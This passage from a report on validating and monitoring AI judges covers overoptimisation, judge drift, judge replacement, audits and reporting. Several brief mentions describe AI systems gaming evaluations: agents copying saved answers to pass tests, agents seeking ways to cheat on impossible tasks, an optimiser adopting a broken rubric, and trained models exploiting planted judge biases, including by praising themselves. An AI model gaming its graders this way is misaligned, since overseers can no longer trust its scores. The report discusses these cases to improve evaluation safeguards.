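Dropping criteria reduced the decline but hardly changed the peak. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a score about ten points higher than training for longer with random criteria. The method requires few resources and is worth adding, but a team still needs to know when to stop training.

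The hidden judge in that study cost 20 times as much per word as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose when to stop training without an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then calculated how much less probable those answers were for the same model without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the reference models' score peaked. The training judge's own score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no useful signal for when to stop the runs with the weak judge. But the method can't detect faults in the rubric, since it measures only how well the model has absorbed it.

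A softer limit for best-of-n is to pick a candidate at random, where higher-scoring candidates get a higher probability, so that one overrated candidate doesn't always win. In the robot experiments, this helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

### Deterministic checks

A simple program can catch some failures. In an early version of Wahi's system, an optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any ratings, and the software filled in 3 out of 5 for every rating. These defaults were closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt. Checking that the output contained the required ratings would have prevented the system from adopting it.

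Wahi now has programs check every change and doesn't let a language model override a rejection. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, and three contained instructions for the agent to read files or run commands. These figures come from one engineer's systems and don't show how many bad changes got through.

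Fixed rules also have faults. The default rating of 3 was one such rule, and another marked correct quotations from contracts as failures if they left out too many words. Fixed rules work best for narrow requirements with a clear answer, such as a file having the right format or a program passing its tests.

One of the checks is a test case that no honest system can pass. Wahi discovered its value by accident, when the agents that had copied saved answers also passed a case with a nonsensical expected answer. A perfect score now triggers an investigation. But this method carries a risk, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face started looking for ways to cheat after receiving impossible tasks. Evaluators should plant such cases only in a sealed environment, and should have a way to give an agent credit for reporting that a task can't be done.

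### When optimisation has still improved the outcome

Optimising an imperfect readout often improves a model's performance before making it worse. In the health experiments by Wang and colleagues, training without a planted bias raised the score on HealthBench, a test with marking criteria written by physicians, from 42.8% to 47.4%. Two of the three models that learned to exploit a planted bias also scored higher than the untrained model, at 43.2% and 44.4%. The third, which learned to praise itself, scored lower, at 36.1%.

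How far the gains continue depends largely on how accurately the judge scores very good answers, because optimisation soon stops producing mediocre ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that this matters more than average accuracy over all answers. The comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues is consistent with that, although their judges also differed in overall accuracy. With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the stronger judge it was still rising when training ended. These gains were also scored by a judge, and both trained models lost the rubric-free comparison.

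Evidence from real users is rarer. Nubank's customers were happier with the versions of its card-delivery agent that had fewer judged failures, but the bank deployed only about ten versions, so it probably optimized against its judges far less than the experiments above did.

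## Keeping a readout valid in use and reporting it

A readout can also become inaccurate even if nobody is optimising against it. Suppose the company validated its judge in January and still uses it in June. By then, the supplier may have updated the judge, the assistant may write in a different style, customers may ask about new medicines, and the pharmacists may follow revised guidelines. Any of these changes can make the error rates measured in January wrong, and no single check detects all of them.

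| What changed | Check that detects it | Check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge: a new version, prompt or server setting | Regrading a fixed set of labelled answers | Tracking the average score, which also moves when the assistant changes |
| The assistant: a new style or new kinds of mistake | Labelling a random sample of new answers | Regrading the fixed set |
| The tasks: questions about new medicines | Labelling extra answers on the new topics | A small random sample, which may contain few of them |
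| The experts' standards | Having experts relabel old answers without seeing the old labels | Regrading the fixed set with the judge |
| The users, where a model simulates them | Repeating the trial with people | Rerunning the simulator |

### What a fixed labelled set can detect

A judge model can change without notice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that companies hosting the same model may run it in materially different ways. If the judge changes and the average score falls, the team can't tell whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter.

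*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the outputs it grades by using *anchors*, a set of outputs with human labels. The current judge regrades one anchor after every few new outputs. The anchors and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

The anchor set has to be large enough to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product. Li simulated streams of 1,200 assistant answers in which the judge changed after the 300th. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which moved the average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors regraded after every fifth answer, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors regraded after every twentieth answer, it did so in only four. When the judge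 became much harsher, the method with the smaller set wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, and a team relying on that result would have rolled back a healthy product. The error occurred because the product monitor raised an alarm before the anchors had supplied enough evidence.

Even a large fixed set can't reveal new errors the judge makes on new outputs. In the earlier example of customers asking harder questions, the judge still accepted 66% of answers after the assistant's true success rate had fallen to 40%. It would also have graded the old answers exactly as before. The score and the anchors would have looked normal, and only labels on the new answers would have revealed the problem.

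Netflix collected such labels every week during a five-week trial. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges, which check short texts explaining why the service recommends a title. At least three people labelled each of about 300 texts a week, with extra weight on newer titles. The sample included texts that the judges had rejected, because a sample of only published texts would miss good ones that a judge wrongly blocked. The team measured how well the judge and each person agreed with the majority label. It set an alert for when the judge's agreement fell more than two standard deviations below the average person's, and the alert did not go off during the trial.

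This rule allows for weeks with hard cases, but it can become too lenient. If three people match the majority on 95%, 90% and 85% of the texts, the judge has to reach 80%. If they match it on 95%, 80% and 65%, the judge has to reach only 50%. Adding a fixed minimum would prevent this.

Reading the texts also revealed problems that the agreement figures would not have shown. Some texts compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and others met every required criterion but were confusing. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines that both the people and the judges follow. Labels made under the old guidelines are then out of date, so a team that revises its guidelines also has to relabel its fixed set.

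### Replacing a judge

A newer judge isn't necessarily better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared judges along two upgrade paths by having each model grade the same answers. One path consisted of four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other of four MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7. The answers came from LLMBar (419 pairs designed to be hard to judge), PandaLM (894 pairs), Chatbot Arena (1,997 comparisons) and a set of 200 technical answers marked on a three-level scale.

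Only two of 18 tests of a single upgrade step showed a significant gain after correction for multiple testing. Both were for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also improved it on Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax step changed accuracy on the paired answers by more than 2.2 points. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 judge was no more accurate than the smallest.

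Two judges with similar accuracy can still disagree on many individual answers, so they aren't interchangeable. If each is right 75% of the time and they are never wrong on the same answer, they disagree on half of the answers. In Li's test, switching Gemini versions barely changed the average scores, but the two versions gave exactly the same score only 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the criterion and dataset.

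A team that wants to replace its judge should therefore do the following:

1. Run both judges on the same current outputs and on stored outputs from earlier versions of the system. If the supplier has withdrawn the old judge, use its saved verdicts. This reveals how far the scores will move, without any new labels.
2. Have experts label a random sample from each system, to measure both judges' error rates, plus extra outputs on which the judges disagree. For pass-or-fail verdicts, only the disagreements determine which judge is more accurate, because everywhere else they are both right or both wrong.
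3. Adopt the new judge only if its errors on each system are within the limit the team has set.
4. Restate the old scores by regrading the stored outputs with the new judge, and publish both sets of scores for the period when the judges overlapped.
5. Keep the old judge available. Kong and colleagues require a manual review before a revised judge goes live, and they keep the previous version so that they can restore it.

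Shifting all the old scores by the same amount can't replace regrading, because a new judge can change different systems' scores by different amounts. Suppose the old and new judges both have a sensitivity of 0.9, but specificity rises from 0.7 to 0.9. For a system that is right 60% of the time, the reported rate falls from 66% to 58%. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the rate falls only from 84% to 82%. Subtracting eight points from both would put the stronger system six points too low. Scores that the team has already corrected with PPI++ don't need restating, because they estimate the experts' figure whichever judge produced the verdicts.

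### When the readout decides what gets measured

Using a readout to release changes without a live test requires trial-level surrogacy, and it also makes fresh labels harder to get. In Schultzberg's example, the team runs A/B tests only on changes with middling judged scores, so it has no outcomes for the changes it ships untested, which are the ones that can harm customers. Schultzberg proves that the team can't tell from its A/B tests how many of the untested changes failed, because the test results could be the same whether none failed or all did.

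In a simulation, a team considers 150 changes in each round. From the seventh round on, true gains in the evaluation beyond two points stop adding to customers' gains and start to reduce them slightly, as might happen if developers had learned to make changes that the judge scores highly. The team still ships about 19 changes a round, but the share that fail to help customers rises to 31%, although the rule was supposed to keep it to at most 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

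The team can recover the missing outcomes through random audits, which are live tests on a random sample of the changes it would otherwise have shipped untested. An audit needn't delay the release, since most users can get the new version while a small group keeps the old one. The selection has to be random because engineers who choose which changes to audit may avoid the ones most likely to fail.

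When the simulated team audited 40% of its shipped changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 rounds or about 27 audits. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 to 23 per run. Auditing a smaller share of changes would take less work but reveal problems later, and Schultzberg does not say which rate is best.

### Fixed audits and continuous monitoring

For individual outputs, planning an audit takes little calculation. Suppose the company sends patients every answer that its judge accepts, and pharmacists check a random 60 of these answers without finding a mistake. If 5% of the accepted answers were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. With n clean audits, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

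1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 60 audits find no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 4.9%. One mistake would raise the bound to 7.7%, and the company would need 93 audits with no more than one mistake to bring it down to 5%. To establish a rate below 1%, it would need 299 audits with no mistakes. The judge in the running example would almost certainly fail the audit of 60, since 18% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

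Counting failures works less well for product changes, because an A/B test is noisy and can make a harmful change look helpful. Schultzberg instead checks whether the audited changes gain as much on average as the model predicted (0.38 points in the example).

The results of a fixed audit also apply only to the period it covers. If the company spreads 60 audits evenly over a year and 20% of the accepted answers are wrong from December on, there is a 33% chance that none of the five December audits will find an error.

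The company could check for a change after every new label, but repeating an ordinary significance test this way gives too many false alarms. Li ran a 5% test on a rolling window after each regraded anchor, which Li describes as the industry default. The test raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Li instead uses a betting test, which also works when new expert labels arrive a few at a time. Suppose the judge misgraded 10% of answers when the team validated it. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each new label on a randomly chosen answer, it doubles the stake if the judge was wrong and multiplies it by 8/9 if the judge was right. If the error rate is still 10%, these bets are fair (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1), and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team looks. The stake typically reaches 20 after about 70 labels if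 the error rate is 20% from the start, and after about 25 if it is 30%.

An increase in the error rate takes longer to detect if it comes later, because earlier correct verdicts have already shrunk the test's stake. Schultzberg's audit monitor reduces this delay by spreading its bets over many possible dates for the increase. The betting test gives an early warning but not a publishable error rate, so a team that reports one still needs an audit of a planned size.

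### What to report

Readers can judge a score based on readouts only if they know how the team produced and checked it. A report should include:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| The judge's exact version, host, prompt and settings | Each can change the scores, and nobody can repeat the evaluation without them |
| How and when the team chose the labelled items, and who labelled them | PPI assumes a random sample of the set that the score describes |
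| Agreement with the experts, and error rates for each system | Good overall agreement can hide errors that reverse a comparison |
| The correction, and which system its labels came from | Labels borrowed from another system can make a comparison worse |
| An interval that includes the uncertainty from the labels | An interval based on verdicts alone shrinks around the wrong value |
| The effective sample size, next to the number of labels | It tells readers how much the judge added |
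| The number of unreadable verdicts and how the software handled them | A default verdict can look like a real one |

The company might report that 59.9% of answers were correct by the pharmacists' standard (95% interval 52% to 68%). This estimate uses 100 labels on randomly chosen answers and 1,000 judge verdicts, corrected with PPI++, and is about as precise as an estimate from 153 labels alone.

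Unreadable verdicts are easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and final accuracy was up to 31.7 points higher than first-round accuracy. But their program had recorded every first-round verdict it couldn't read as a vote for answer A. They hadn't saved the judges' raw text, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

### Official guidance

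Government bodies now recommend some of these practices. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, described in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Arawjo, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals, and a 2026 guide from the Canadian AI Safety Institute calls for "error mitigation" when language models act as judges. Arawjo objects that such guidance often doesn't recommend specific methods.

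The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published in July 2026, builds on the NIST draft and is more specific about judges. It asks evaluators to:

- validate a judge against human judgments on a representative sample
- keep the judge's logs
- record the model version, provider and settings
- report uncertainty.

It mentions PPI as an option and recommends periodic human review alongside automated grading. It also warns that deciding to automate can lead evaluators to measure whatever is easy for a machine to score.

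The guidance overstates the benefit of using the same grader for every model. It recommends this so that evaluators compare the outputs rather than differences in how they were judged, but the same grader can err more often on one system than on another. Evaluators should therefore also report the grader's errors for each system, a step the guidance omits.

### When to return to direct measurement

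A team should decide in advance what would make it stop relying on a readout, because by the time a problem appears, it may have a release waiting. It should return to direct measurement if:

- the judge has changed and nobody has labelled a sample of the new version's verdicts
- the upper bound from the latest audit is above the error the team said it could tolerate
- ρ² has fallen below 0.2 or there are fewer than 15 labels, the limits that Arawjo suggests
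- the system, the tasks or the kind of change lies outside the population the team validated
- a monitor on the audited changes has raised an alarm.

After such an alarm, adjusting the threshold may not be enough. In Schultzberg's simulation, a team that kept shipping and refitted its rule with the audit results still had a failure rate of 36%. No threshold could have met the promised 10%, because even at the safest judged score, 21% of changes failed to help. The audited team instead sent every change of that kind back to live testing. Those tests produce new pairs of judged and real effects, and the team can resume shipping on the readout once the new pairs alone support doing so.
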